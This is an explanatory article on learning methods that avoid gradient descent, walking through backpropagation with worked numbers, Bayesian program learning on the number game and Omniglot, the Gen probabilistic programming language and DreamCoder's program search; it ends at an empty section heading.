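# Learning without gradient descent: program synthesis, probabilistic programs, evolution and active inference, and what they would mean for AI safety research

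## How gradient-based learning works and what would count as replacing it

Gradient descent trains a mathematical model by repeatedly moving its adjustable numbers a small step in the direction that most reduces its error. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems learn this way, including large language models, which power chatbots and produce text by predicting the next word or word fragment. A minority of researchers and companies think another method should replace it. Some search for computer programs that reproduce the data, or work out which programs are most probable given the data. Others evolve neural networks by variation and selection, build agents based on active inference (a theory from neuroscience), or look for learning rules closer to those of the brain. The dispute matters for AI safety because much safety research studies networks trained by gradient descent, and some of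 its tools require gradients.

### One step, worked by hand

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple arithmetic. Its parameters, most of them weights on the connections between layers, are the numbers that training changes. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) uses half the squared difference between actual and desired output, summed over all outputs and examples. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that give how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small constant, the step size, and subtracts the result from the parameter.

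Two parameters are enough to show the procedure. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by w₁ to get an intermediate value h, and then multiplies h by w₂ to get its output y. Let x = 2, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, and let the desired output be 4. The forward pass gives h = 2 and y = 6, so the loss is ½(6 − 4)² = 2. The backward pass starts from the loss and works towards the input:

- slope for y: 6 − 4 = 2
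- slope for w₂: 2 × h = 4
- slope for h: 2 × w₂ = 6
- slope for w₁: 6 × x = 12

With a step size of 0.02, w₁ becomes 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 and w₂ becomes 3 − 0.08 = 2.92. The output is then about 4.44, and the loss has fallen from 2 to about 0.10. Training a real network repeats this step many times, usually on a small random batch of examples each time.

Backpropagation is the backward pass, which computes the slopes, and gradient descent is the update that follows. The backward pass solves credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a system were responsible for an error. Rumelhart and his co-authors noted that suitable learning rules are fairly easy to find when inputs connect directly to outputs. Finding them is harder when there are "hidden" units like h, whose correct values nobody knows because the training example specified only what y should be.

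Their best illustration was a small network that learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. They trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the remaining four right. After training, one hidden unit distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family, although nothing in the input labelled any of these. The method uses only the local slope of the error, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged this, but found that their networks very rarely got stuck at a much worse solution, and that adding a few connections usually let them avoid doing so.

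### What a gradient costs

A more obvious way to find the slopes is to change one parameter at a time and run the model again. Raising w₁ from 1 to 1.001 increases the loss from 2 to about 2.012, which gives a slope of roughly 12. This method needs no backward pass, but a model with n parameters needs about n forward passes to produce one gradient.

Backpropagation computes all n slopes together. It is a special case of a general technique, the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) reports that this technique takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times as much. For a network with one billion parameters and a forward pass of a hundredth of a second, backpropagation computes the gradient in a few hundredths of a second. Changing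 the parameters one at a time would take ten million seconds, or nearly four months, for a single step.

The saving comes from reusing slopes. In the example above, the slope for h is computed once, and in a larger network the same number would serve every parameter that feeds into h. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls the general result the "cheap gradient principle": computing the gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed for the function, and that constant does not depend on the number of parameters. Baydin and colleagues timed reverse mode on a formula from fluid physics. With 8 variables, reverse mode took 2.2 times as long as the formula itself, and one-at-a-time differences took 6.9 times as long. With 50 variables, the figures were 2.0 and 28.6.

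Trying random directions instead of one parameter at a time avoids the billion passes, but in a large network a random direction is almost at right angles to the one that helps. *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation* (2025) explains that the overlap between a random direction and the true gradient shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, the overlap is roughly 0.00003.

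Backpropagation must store the intermediate results of the forward pass (h, in the example), which takes memory, and it works only where the loss has usable slopes. Computing each gradient efficiently also doesn't make a method data-efficient or its results easy to understand, and most of the critics' complaints are about problems like these. Still, anyone who gives up backpropagation on a large network loses a very large saving in computation and has to recover it elsewhere.

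### Training stages, and Bayes' rule

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining trains the network to predict the next fragment of text across a huge, general body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as following instructions. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a score, called a reward, and training makes the actions that scored well more probable. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common forms for language models, one with rewards derived from human feedback and one with rewards from automatic checks of the answer. The reward needs no slope, because training computes the gradient through the probabilities that the network assigned to its own actions. All three stages therefore normally rely on backpropagation.

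Several of the alternatives are based on probability instead. Bayes' rule starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the data arrive. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. If two candidate programs have priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and the data are twenty times as probable under the second, the second program's posterior is (0.1 × 20) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 20) = 2 / 2.9, or about 0.69.

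### Why comparisons start in 2012

Backpropagation became famous in 1986 but then fell out of favour, at least for image recognition. It returned to favour through ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), no team entered a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) in 2010 or 2011. One team did in 2012, and by 2014 nearly all the entries were deep learning models.

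The 2012 entry was AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who also co-wrote the 1986 paper. In ImageNet's published results, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4% using only the supplied data and 15.3% with extra data, while the next team had 26.2%. An answer counted as an error if the right label was not among five guesses. The Oxford team, which lost to AlexNet, also used gradients. According to its abstract, it fitted a final classifier to human-designed image features using a sub-gradient method, a close relative of gradient descent. AlexNet's advantage was that it learned every layer by backpropagation, starting from raw pixels.

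The prologue to the 2017 reprint of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* argues that deep networks fell short in the 1980s because they needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation than anyone then had. This makes 2012 a reasonable starting point for comparing methods, since large datasets and fast processors have been available to every school of thought from about then on. But critics can fairly respond that one of the rival methods could also be short of resources, as deep networks were for the quarter of a century when they looked like a disappointment.

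### The five complaints

The first complaint is that gradient descent needs too much data. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) set the challenge of learning tasks from as little training data as people need. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), while a child has encountered perhaps 100 million words by age 13.

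The cause of the gap between children and language models is still uncertain. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted growth curves to the vocabularies of 1,841 children and to small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children. He estimated an exponent that equals 1 when each further exposure to a word counts as much as the one before. The exponent was around 1 for the models and between 10.6 and 13.3 for the children, so for the children later exposures counted for far more than earlier ones. This suggests that children learn in a different way, beyond having different material to learn from. Frank does not attribute the difference to gradient descent. His candidate explanations include children's maturing memory and processing speed, and their growing skill at using the language they already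 know to infer the rest.

A second complaint is that networks cannot keep learning. Developers freeze the weights before release because further training on new material tends to damage what the network learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. *TFGN* (2026), a preprint that proposes a remedy, describes every deployed frontier language model as frozen at its last checkpoint. Bayesian inference offers a solution in theory, since the posterior from the old tasks can serve as the prior for the next, as Hou and colleagues point out.

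A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks to distinguish one pair of image classes after another. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the networks typically did about as well as a model with no hidden layers, or worse. Randomly resetting a small fraction of little-used units, while leaving backpropagation otherwise unchanged, fixed the problem. They conclude that sustained deep learning requires a random component that does not come from gradients. That seems too strong for this experiment, because an ordinary penalty on large weights also kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks. Their experiment with a simulated walking robot supports the conclusion better, because the penalty helped but adding the random resets worked better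 overall.

The third complaint is that gradient descent is bad at finding discrete algorithms, meaning exact step-by-step procedures such as sorting a list. Programs change in jumps, so no slope leads from "repeat three times" to "repeat until the list is empty", and a slightly different threshold in an if-statement usually has no effect. Automatic differentiation can handle code with branches and loops, but Baydin and colleagues describe it as "blind" to them, because it differentiates only the arithmetic along the path the program took and gives no information about paths it could have taken.

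The fourth objection is opacity. Training produces a mass of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read as an explanation. This objection predates the current boom. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

The last complaint is that backpropagation is biologically implausible, and the 1986 paper itself says that the procedure is not a plausible model of learning in brains. In the worked example, the slope for w₁ depended on the value of w₂, a weight elsewhere in the network, and it is hard to see how a synapse would get that information. Biological implausibility is not in itself a defect in an engineered system, so it is a reason to replace backpropagation only if the brain needs so little data because of the way it learns.

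### Three degrees of replacement, and three questions

Of these complaints, biological implausibility applies mainly to backpropagation. The trouble with discrete algorithms applies to gradients, however they are computed. Opacity applies to large neural networks, and a network of a billion weights produced by evolution would be no easier to interpret. Calls to "replace gradient descent" can therefore mean replacing backpropagation, gradients in general, or large neural networks.

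The smallest change is to replace only backpropagation. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) does this with a "forward gradient", which is computed by picking a random direction, finding the exact slope in that direction during the forward pass, and using the result to estimate the whole gradient. This still trains a neural network by gradient descent. A bigger change is to keep the network but replace gradients, as evolution strategies do by trying many random changes to the weights and moving towards those that scored well. The biggest change is to replace the neural network itself with a program or an explicit probability model.

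Simulations without neural networks can still use gradients, and engineers routinely differentiate simulations of this kind for fluids and the atmosphere. "Gradient-free" is therefore best kept for learning that never computes the gradient of an error by differentiating through the model. This definition excludes the forward gradient.

We can compare the proposals by asking what the system learns (weights, a program, or a probability model), what guides the search for it (a gradient, a score, a probability, or rules of thumb written by people), and which components are still trained by gradient descent. AlexNet learns weights, a gradient guides the search, and gradient descent trains every component.

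The third question is often the most awkward, because many systems that search for programs use a neural network to suggest which programs to try. The successes of these hybrid systems are not simply evidence against gradient descent, since the trained network may account for most of them. That network can also still go wrong in all the ways other trained networks can.

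## Bayesian program learning and probabilistic programming

Bayes' rule becomes a learning method when the hypotheses are computer programs. Each program's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, the probability that the program would produce the observed data. This requires no neural network or gradient, but it does require a sensible prior over programs and a way to find the few good programs among a vast number of bad ones, which has turned out to be the harder problem.

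The usual prior favours short programs. If a program takes L bits to write down, its prior is proportional to 2^(−L), so every extra bit halves it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, called the description length:

description length = L + log₂(1 / likelihood)

The second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data once the program is known. The most probable program is therefore the one that gives the shortest description of program and data together. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe a similar idea in psychological research, which tried to explain why people find some concepts harder to learn than others by the complexity of their definitions.

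### The number game

Joshua Tenenbaum studied this kind of reasoning in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* by having eight people play a guessing game. In the game, a short computer program accepts some whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. Each player saw a few randomly chosen numbers that the program accepts, then rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. When the examples were 16, 8, 2 and 64, players rated powers of two near 1 and all other numbers near 0. Those four examples also fit the rule "even numbers", so logic alone doesn't explain the players' confidence.

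The likelihood does. If the examples are random draws from the accepted set, a rule that covers k numbers gives each example a probability of 1/k. Between 1 and 100 there are six powers of two, from 2 to 64, and fifty even numbers:

- powers of two: (1/6)⁴ = 1 in 1,296
- even numbers: (1/50)⁴ = 1 in 6,250,000

The ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800. Tenenbaum's model gives these two rules equal priors, so the posterior favours powers of two by the same factor. After the single example 16, the ratio is only about 8, and many other rules remain plausible. Players' ratings were also much vaguer after one example.

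The full model contains 5,083 rules. Of these, 5,050 are intervals such as "16 to 23", and the rest are mathematical properties such as squares or multiples of a small number. To predict whether a new number belongs, the model averages over all the rules, weighting each by its posterior probability. Its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version that ignored the sizes of the sets accounted for 74%, and one that used only the smallest rule consistent with the examples accounted for 47%.

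Choosing rules by likelihood alone would lead to overfitting. The rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" covers only four numbers, so the four examples are (6/4)⁴ ≈ 5 times as probable under it as under "powers of two". Tenenbaum leaves such rules off his list. A prior based on program length penalises them automatically: naming one number out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits, so naming two exceptions divides the prior by 10,000. The simpler rule is then about 2,000 times as probable as the one with exceptions. Enough evidence can still outweigh the prior, and after 23 examples without a 4 or a 32, the rule with exceptions would be more probable.

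But a program's length depends on the programming language. "Powers of two" is short only if the language has a compact way to express powers. So whoever designs the language decides which generalisations come easily, unless the system learns its own language, as the later system DreamCoder tries to do.

### Drawing letters with programs

A computer can score 5,083 rules one at a time, but as programs get longer, there are soon too many to score this way. With 20 possible instructions, there are about ten trillion ten-step programs. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) applies Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) to a much larger space. BPL learns a new handwritten character from a single image. It represents the character as a probabilistic program, which is a program that makes random choices and so defines a probability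 distribution over its outcomes, in this case drawings of the character.

The data came from Omniglot, which the team made for the purpose. It has 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Hebrew, Korean and an invented script from the television series *Futurama*. Online participants drew the characters with a mouse or trackpad, and the team recorded their movements as well as the finished images.

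BPL assumes that a character comes about in the following way:

1. Choose the number of strokes. A stroke is everything drawn between putting the pen down and lifting it.
2. Divide each stroke into sub-strokes, which are simple movements separated by brief pauses. Choose each from a library of 1,250 basic movements, with probabilities that depend on the movement before.
3. Set the size of each sub-stroke and its exact shape, a smooth curve with five control points.
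4. Choose how each stroke relates to earlier ones. About 50% begin somewhere along an earlier stroke, 11% at the end of one, 5% at the start of one, and 34% independently.
5. To make an individual drawing, add small random errors to the shapes, sizes and positions, then turn the pen's path into ink on a grid of 105 by 105 pixels.

The first four steps define the character and the fifth produces one drawing of it. Their joint probability is

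P(character) × P(drawing | character) × P(image | drawing)

The first factor is the prior over programs. It acts somewhat like a length penalty, since each extra movement multiplies the prior by another probability, but it also reflects which movements people make.

Learning a new character means running this process backwards, from pixels to strokes. General-purpose sampling methods were slow and tended to get stuck, so Lake and colleagues wrote a search specifically for drawings. It first thins the ink to lines one pixel wide and finds their ends and junctions. A simulated pen then takes a random walk along the lines, favoring straight paths, until it has covered them all. The search penalizes lifting the pen as much as a 45-degree turn, and retracing a line as much as a 90-degree turn. Many such walks produce a set of candidate stroke sequences.

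The search then divides the strokes into sub-strokes and keeps the candidates that score best under the model. A numerical optimiser adjusts the candidates' curves to match the pixels. Finally, the search tries other stroke orders and directions, and splits or merges strokes until the score stops improving.

To classify a second image, BPL takes the five best programs for each known character, refits them to the new image and computes how probable that image is under each character. The refitting uses gradient-based optimisation, and the model blurs its renderings partly to make the gradients better behaved. BPL contains no neural network and finds the structure of its programs without gradients, but it relies on gradients for continuous details such as the exact course of a curve.

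### What BPL achieved, and what it was given

In the main test, the learner sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to pick out the same character from 20 in that alphabet, all drawn by someone else. Random guessing is wrong 95% of the time. Lake and colleagues measured an error rate of 4.5% for 40 people and 3.3% for BPL. A standard convolutional network, the same type of image-recognition network as AlexNet, had an error rate of 13.5%. A "Siamese" network, which other researchers had trained to judge whether two images show the same character, had an error rate of 8.0%. People could probably do better than 4.5%, because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

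Before it was tested on learning from one example, BPL had trained on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets, or roughly 19,000 drawings. It learned the library of movements from about 55,000 recorded sub-strokes. It also learned which movements tend to follow one another, where strokes usually begin, how often each relation occurs and how much two drawings of the same character differ. The standard network trained on images of the same characters, without the pen recordings.

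Lake and colleagues supplied the rest themselves. They decided that characters consist of strokes and sub-strokes, chose the four kinds of relation, wrote the ink model and designed the search. They acknowledge that the overall model's causal structure is "prewired", and they list things it lacks, such as notions of symmetry, parallel lines and optional elements like the bar across a 7.

In ablations, the researchers disabled one ingredient at a time, and the results suggest that this knowledge accounts for much of the model's accuracy. When they allowed only a single continuous stroke, so that characters no longer had parts, the error rate rose to 14.0%, about the same as for the standard network. When they replaced the learned estimates of how much drawings vary with values three times too large, it rose to 11.0%. With a poor model of handwriting, Bayesian inference was therefore not much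 more accurate than a neural network.

With a good model, though, BPL needed much less background data. When the team retrained it on two different sets of only five alphabets each, its error rates were 4.3% and 4.0%, while the standard network's rose to 24.0% and 22.3%. This is the best evidence for BPL's sample efficiency, but it comes from a field where people already knew how the data arise and could write that knowledge down.

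BPL can also draw characters, which the team tested with "visual Turing tests." Judges saw drawings by people and by BPL and tried to identify the machine's, so a score of 50% means they couldn't tell. For new examples of a given character they scored 52%, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. When they watched films of the characters being drawn, they scored 59%, so they could sometimes recognize BPL by the order and direction of its strokes. For new characters with no alphabet to imitate, they scored 51%.

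In a fourth test, people and the model drew new characters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet. The judges' average accuracy of 49% in telling the drawings apart is less impressive for the model than it looks, because 8 of the 35 judges scored significantly above chance and 10 significantly below it. Judges who were consistently wrong had presumably noticed a difference but misread it, so about half the judges may have been able to distinguish the human drawings from the machine's.

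### Neural networks catch up on classification

The team intended Omniglot as a challenge to build one model that could classify characters, break them into strokes and do all the kinds of drawing as well as people. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed three years of attempts. Researchers had concentrated on classification, and many had made the task easier. The most popular version mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart. It also rotated the background characters by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted each rotation as a new character, which gave models four times as many characters to learn from.

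To make the comparison fair, Lake and his co-authors retrained one of the leading methods, prototypical networks, on the original task. These networks use meta-learning, which means they practise on thousands of small classification problems to become good at learning from one example. Their error rate was 13.7% on the original task, compared with 4.0% on the popular version. The table gives error rates for the original test, in which all 20 characters come from one alphabet.

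| | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets | 30 alphabets, with added rotations or distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | – |
| Siamese network | – | – | 8.0% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | – | – |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% |

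The last row shows results for a neural network that compares two images by alternating its attention between them. When rotated characters and distorted images were added to its training data, it made fewer errors than BPL or people. Lake and his co-authors object that people know only a few alphabets and that the extra characters defeat the purpose of the test. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn as people do, but it matters little to an engineer who can easily generate rotated images.

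Researchers had worked much less on the other tasks, and no new system had attempted all five. Neural networks could produce good new examples of some characters, but for others the examples varied too much or too little. According to the 2019 review, the networks would probably not pass a visual Turing test, though nobody had run one.

Soon afterwards, BPL lost the accuracy advantage it had held for about six years on its best-known task, classification. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) describes a network designed to match parts of one image with parts of another, and reports better-than-human accuracy on the original single-alphabet test without augmented data. The network was trained by gradient descent, with a helpful assumption about how to compare images built into its design. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) cites near-perfect scores on Omniglot as a reason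 for building a harder dataset.

Brenden Lake later turned to trained networks. In 2023 he and Marco Baroni published *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, which deals with a different problem, combining known words in new ways. Someone who learns that "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times" can work out "dax fep" without having seen it. Critics had long argued that neural networks couldn't do this reliably. Lake and Baroni trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on many small puzzles. Each had its own invented grammar, so the network could succeed only by inferring the rules from that puzzle's examples. On new puzzles of the same kind, it did about as well as people and made similar mistakes.

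BPL built human knowledge of structure into the model, whereas the 2023 work put it into the training tasks, which the researchers generated from explicit grammars, and used backpropagation for the learning. The result undermines the claim that a system needs built-in symbolic machinery to combine parts systematically. However, someone still has to supply suitable training tasks, and the network failed on kinds of generalisation it hadn't been trained on, such as producing much longer outputs.

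### General-purpose probabilistic programming

BPL's search works only for handwriting. Probabilistic programming languages aim to be more general. The user describes how the data might have arisen, and the language provides tools for inferring the causes from the data. Gen, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a leading example. Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues (2018) described it in *Gen*, a technical report that preceded a 2019 conference paper.

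Their introductory example fits a straight line to data in which some points are wrong. The model is a short program:

- Draw a slope and an intercept from a bell curve centred on zero.
- Draw a noise level, and a probability that any given point is an outlier.
- For each x, toss a coin weighted by that probability. If the point is an outlier, draw y from a very wide bell curve around zero. If it isn't, draw y from a bell curve around slope × x + intercept, with the noise level as its width.

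Running the program forwards generates synthetic datasets. To learn from a real dataset, the user fixes the y values to those observed and looks for probable values of all the other random choices. Gen stores the random choices made in one run as a "trace", and inference amounts to finding traces with high probability.

Importance sampling is the simplest method. Suppose a program picks one of two coins at random, a fair one or one that lands heads 90% of the time, and tosses it three times, and the observed result is three heads. Importance sampling fixes the tosses at heads and runs the program many times, say 1,000. About 500 runs pick the fair coin, and each gets a weight of 0.5³ = 0.125, the probability of the data given that choice. Each of the other runs gets a weight of 0.9³ = 0.729. The biased coin's share of the total weight is 0.729 / (0.125 + 0.729), or about 0.85, which is its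 posterior probability.

The choices can also come from any "proposal" distribution that might make better guesses than the model, provided that each weight is the trace's probability under the model divided by its probability under the proposal. With this correction, the proposal can be a rule of thumb or a neural network, and the answer still approaches the correct posterior as the number of samples grows.

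Sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering, applies the same idea in stages and suits data that arrive over time. To track a moving object, it keeps a population of guesses about where the object is. At each step, it moves every guess forward in time, weights each one by how well that guess predicts the latest observation, then copies guesses with large weights and drops those with small ones.

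A third family, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from one trace and repeatedly proposes changes to it. In a small example from Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, a change lowers the probability of a trace from 0.0784 to 0.0294, a ratio of 0.375. If the reverse change is equally likely to be proposed, the standard rule accepts this one 37.5% of the time and always accepts changes that raise the probability. Accepting some changes that lower the probability lets the method leave a mediocre explanation and reach a better one.

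### Why inference is expensive

All three methods depend on good guesses, which become rare as the number of unknowns grows. Suppose a human pose has ten joint angles, and each has to fall in the right tenth of its range before the pose resembles the picture. Only one random pose in ten billion will be close enough. Each attempt may also take a lot of computation, because the computer has to render an image of the pose to compare with the data. Unlike a gradient, a random sample that fits badly gives almost no clue about where to look next.

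The remedy is a better proposal, as experiments with Gen illustrate. One task was to recover a three-dimensional body pose from a depth image, in which each pixel records distance from the camera. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a neural network to propose likely poses, using images generated by the model, and then used importance sampling to weight 100 of the network's proposals. This took about 5 seconds per result, while Turing, a rival language that did not support such custom proposals, took 90 seconds and gave less accurate poses. The improvement came from a component trained by gradient descent, so the system is a hybrid.

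Proposals can also be built without neural networks. For a tracking problem, a proposal that the researchers derived by hand gave accurate results in about a tenth of the time the default needed. The default was also slow for the straight line with outliers. The researchers sped it up in one case by starting from an ordinary least-squares fit and then following gradients of the log probability, and in another by using line estimates from a standard algorithm that tolerates outliers. Each time, somebody had to understand the problem well enough to design a shortcut.

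Gen was also much faster than earlier probabilistic languages at running comparable algorithms. On the line-fitting problem, one sampling step took 55 milliseconds in Gen and almost 16 seconds in Venture, an older language. On an easier version of the problem, Gen and the widely used language Stan were about equally fast. These tests compared only probabilistic languages, on five chosen problems, so they don't measure how the approach as a whole compares with deep learning.

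*3DP3* (2021) makes that comparison for one kind of vision. Its model is a program that places solid objects in a scene, specifies which surfaces touch, and renders the depth image a camera would record. Inference then searches for the arrangement whose rendering best matches the real image. The system estimated the positions and orientations of objects more accurately than the deep-learning baselines. It also coped better with unfamiliar viewpoints and partly hidden objects, where it helps to know that objects are solid and rest on one another. But 3DP3 needs three-dimensional models of the objects it looks for, and it can use neural networks to detect objects and suggest their positions. The results therefore support adding explicit physical structure to a vision system much more strongly than they support doing without gradient descent.

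### When language models write the programs

The systems described so far are all limited by the need for an expert to write the model. Language models can now write these models, because they can write code and have learned a great deal about which factors matter in everyday situations. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), by Lionel Wong and colleagues, calls this combination of language models and probabilistic programs a "model synthesis architecture".

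A reader might have to judge the strength of a rowing team from a story in which the team has lost two races and one rower slept badly before the second. In a model synthesis architecture, a language model picks out the relevant considerations and writes a small probabilistic program for this story alone. The program might draw a strength for each rower, reduce it if the rower is tired, and let the stronger boat usually win. Conventional sampling then conditions on the reported results to estimate the team's strength. A loss lowers this estimate by less if it has another explanation, such as tiredness.

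Wong and colleagues tested the architecture on stories about sporting contests, some of which introduced details that no designer could have listed in advance. Its answers were closer to people's judgments than the answers the same language model gave on its own, even when that model reasoned step by step first. The test measured agreement with people rather than correctness, and the stories were short. On larger problems, inference would again require a lot of computation, and no expert would have tuned the program for speed.

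The same approach works for puzzles like the number game. A language model proposes rules in ordinary English, such as "powers of two", and a prior and a likelihood reweight them. Because the language model proposes a few sensible candidates directly, this largely removes the search problem that forced Lake and colleagues to write special code for handwriting.

The inference that follows is still gradient-free. The system weighs hypotheses against the data without changing any network's weights, and what it learns about a new situation is a program that a person can read and correct. A new program also doesn't overwrite the old ones, so catastrophic forgetting isn't an issue at this level. But a network trained by gradient descent on an enormous body of text determines what the program includes. If the language model leaves tiredness out of the rowing program, sampling can't add it. The answer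 will then follow correctly from the wrong model, and a reader of the program can spot the omission only if they know that tiredness should be there.

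## DreamCoder and program search guided by neural networks

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification or reproduces given examples. The simplest method, enumerative search, generates candidate programs one at a time and runs each on the examples until one produces the right outputs. The candidates are usually written in a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose operations suit one kind of problem, such as editing text. A top-down search starts with an empty program and fills its gaps in every permitted way, while a bottom-up search combines small complete programs into larger ones.

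Checking a candidate is quick, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. In the earlier example of a language with 20 operations, a computer that tests a million programs a second needs nearly four months to try all 20¹⁰ programs of ten steps. Suppose someone adds a library routine that replaces several steps, so that the solution takes only four. The enlarged language has 21⁴, or about 194,000, four-step programs, and the same computer can try them all in a fifth of a second.

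In the *DreamCoder* preprint, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) estimate the difficulty of a search as roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible operations at each step. A new routine reduces depth but slightly increases breadth. A neural network can reduce breadth by using the examples to predict which operations are likely. If it narrowed the choice to five operations at each step, the ten-step search would shrink to about ten million candidates and the four-step search to 625.

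### How DreamCoder learns

DreamCoder learns both the library and the network. It starts with a basic language and typically 100 to 200 practice tasks, then cycles through three phases called waking, abstraction and dreaming (Ellis, Wong et al., 2021).

In its wake phase, DreamCoder tries to solve a batch of tasks by enumerating programs, starting with those to which its network assigns the highest probability and stopping at a time limit. For each task, it keeps up to five programs with the highest posterior probability, meaning those that reproduce the examples and are short in the current language.

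In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for code that its solutions share and turns it into library routines. It aims to minimise the length of the library plus the length of all the solutions written with it, so a routine is worth adding only if it shortens the solutions by more than it lengthens the library. The shared code is often hard to see. Suppose one solution doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. Written in basic operations, both are loops with few useful pieces in common. Each has about 10¹⁴ equivalent rewritings, and one rewriting of each contains the same fragment, "apply some function to every element", which programmers call map. DreamCoder finds it in minutes by storing the rewritings in a graph that keeps only one copy of the parts they share.

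In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder trains its "recognition network" by gradient descent. The network takes a task's examples and gives each library routine a probability, which depends on the routine that would call it. Half of the training tasks are replays of tasks already solved, and half are "fantasies", which DreamCoder invents by running random programs built from its library. The practice tasks alone would be too few to train the network, but DreamCoder can invent as many fantasies as it needs.

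For each fantasy, the network learns to predict the most probable program that solves the task, which may be simpler than the random program that produced the fantasy. This discourages pointless steps. In a small arithmetic test, additions of zero fell from 31.9% to 2.5% when Ellis and colleagues trained the network this way. The network runs only once per task, so it barely slows the search.

DreamCoder's library made it easier to find a program that sorts lists. DreamCoder first learned filter, which keeps the elements of a list that pass some test. It used filter to build a routine that finds the largest element, used that routine to build one that finds the nth largest, and used the nth-largest routine to sort lists. The sorting program makes five calls, and the search found it in under ten minutes. The same program needs 32 calls when written in the original operations, and Ellis and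 colleagues estimate that brute force would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

### What it solved, and at what cost

The team tested DreamCoder on eight kinds of problem: processing lists, editing text, drawing with a simulated pen, building block towers, describing text patterns, fitting curves, finding physics formulas and writing basic recursive programs.

DreamCoder was trained on 128 text-editing tasks and then tested on 108 problems from a 2017 competition. With ten minutes for each problem, it solved 3.7% before training and 79.6% afterwards. With the competition's allowance of an hour on eight processors, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best competitor, CVC4. The competition supplied a separate hand-made set of operations for every problem, whereas DreamCoder used one library for all of them. It still performed worse than specialised string-editing systems such as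 FlashFill, the method behind a feature of Microsoft Excel. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that these systems already scored at or near the maximum on the newest problems of this kind.

In drawing and tower building, the full DreamCoder system solved nearly all the test tasks. When either its trained network or its ability to add routines was removed, it never solved more than 60%. DreamCoder is therefore a hybrid that depends heavily on its trained network. When fitting curves, it also uses gradient descent to set the numbers in its formulas.

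DreamCoder's physics result is less impressive than it first appears. The system was given arithmetic, some list operations, and data generated from 60 formulas and mathematical identities. It built vector routines such as the dot product, then a general inverse-square law that it used for both gravity and electric force. It solved 84.3% of the tasks on average and 93.3% in the best of five runs. Its predecessor, EC2, averaged 81.1%, so the new methods added little here. DreamCoder was also tested on the same tasks it had practised on, and somebody had already chosen which quantities to include in the data, which is much of the work in real physics.

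Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. The experiment that used the most computation is also the best test of the method without gradients, because Ellis and colleagues switched off the recognition network. They gave DreamCoder a dozen operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, a way to write recursive functions, and 20 introductory programming exercises. It solved all 20 and reinvented standard routines such as map, but took five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time. Gradient-free search can build a useful library from very little, but on this evidence it needs a lot of computation for simple exercises.

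### Faster compression, and help from language models

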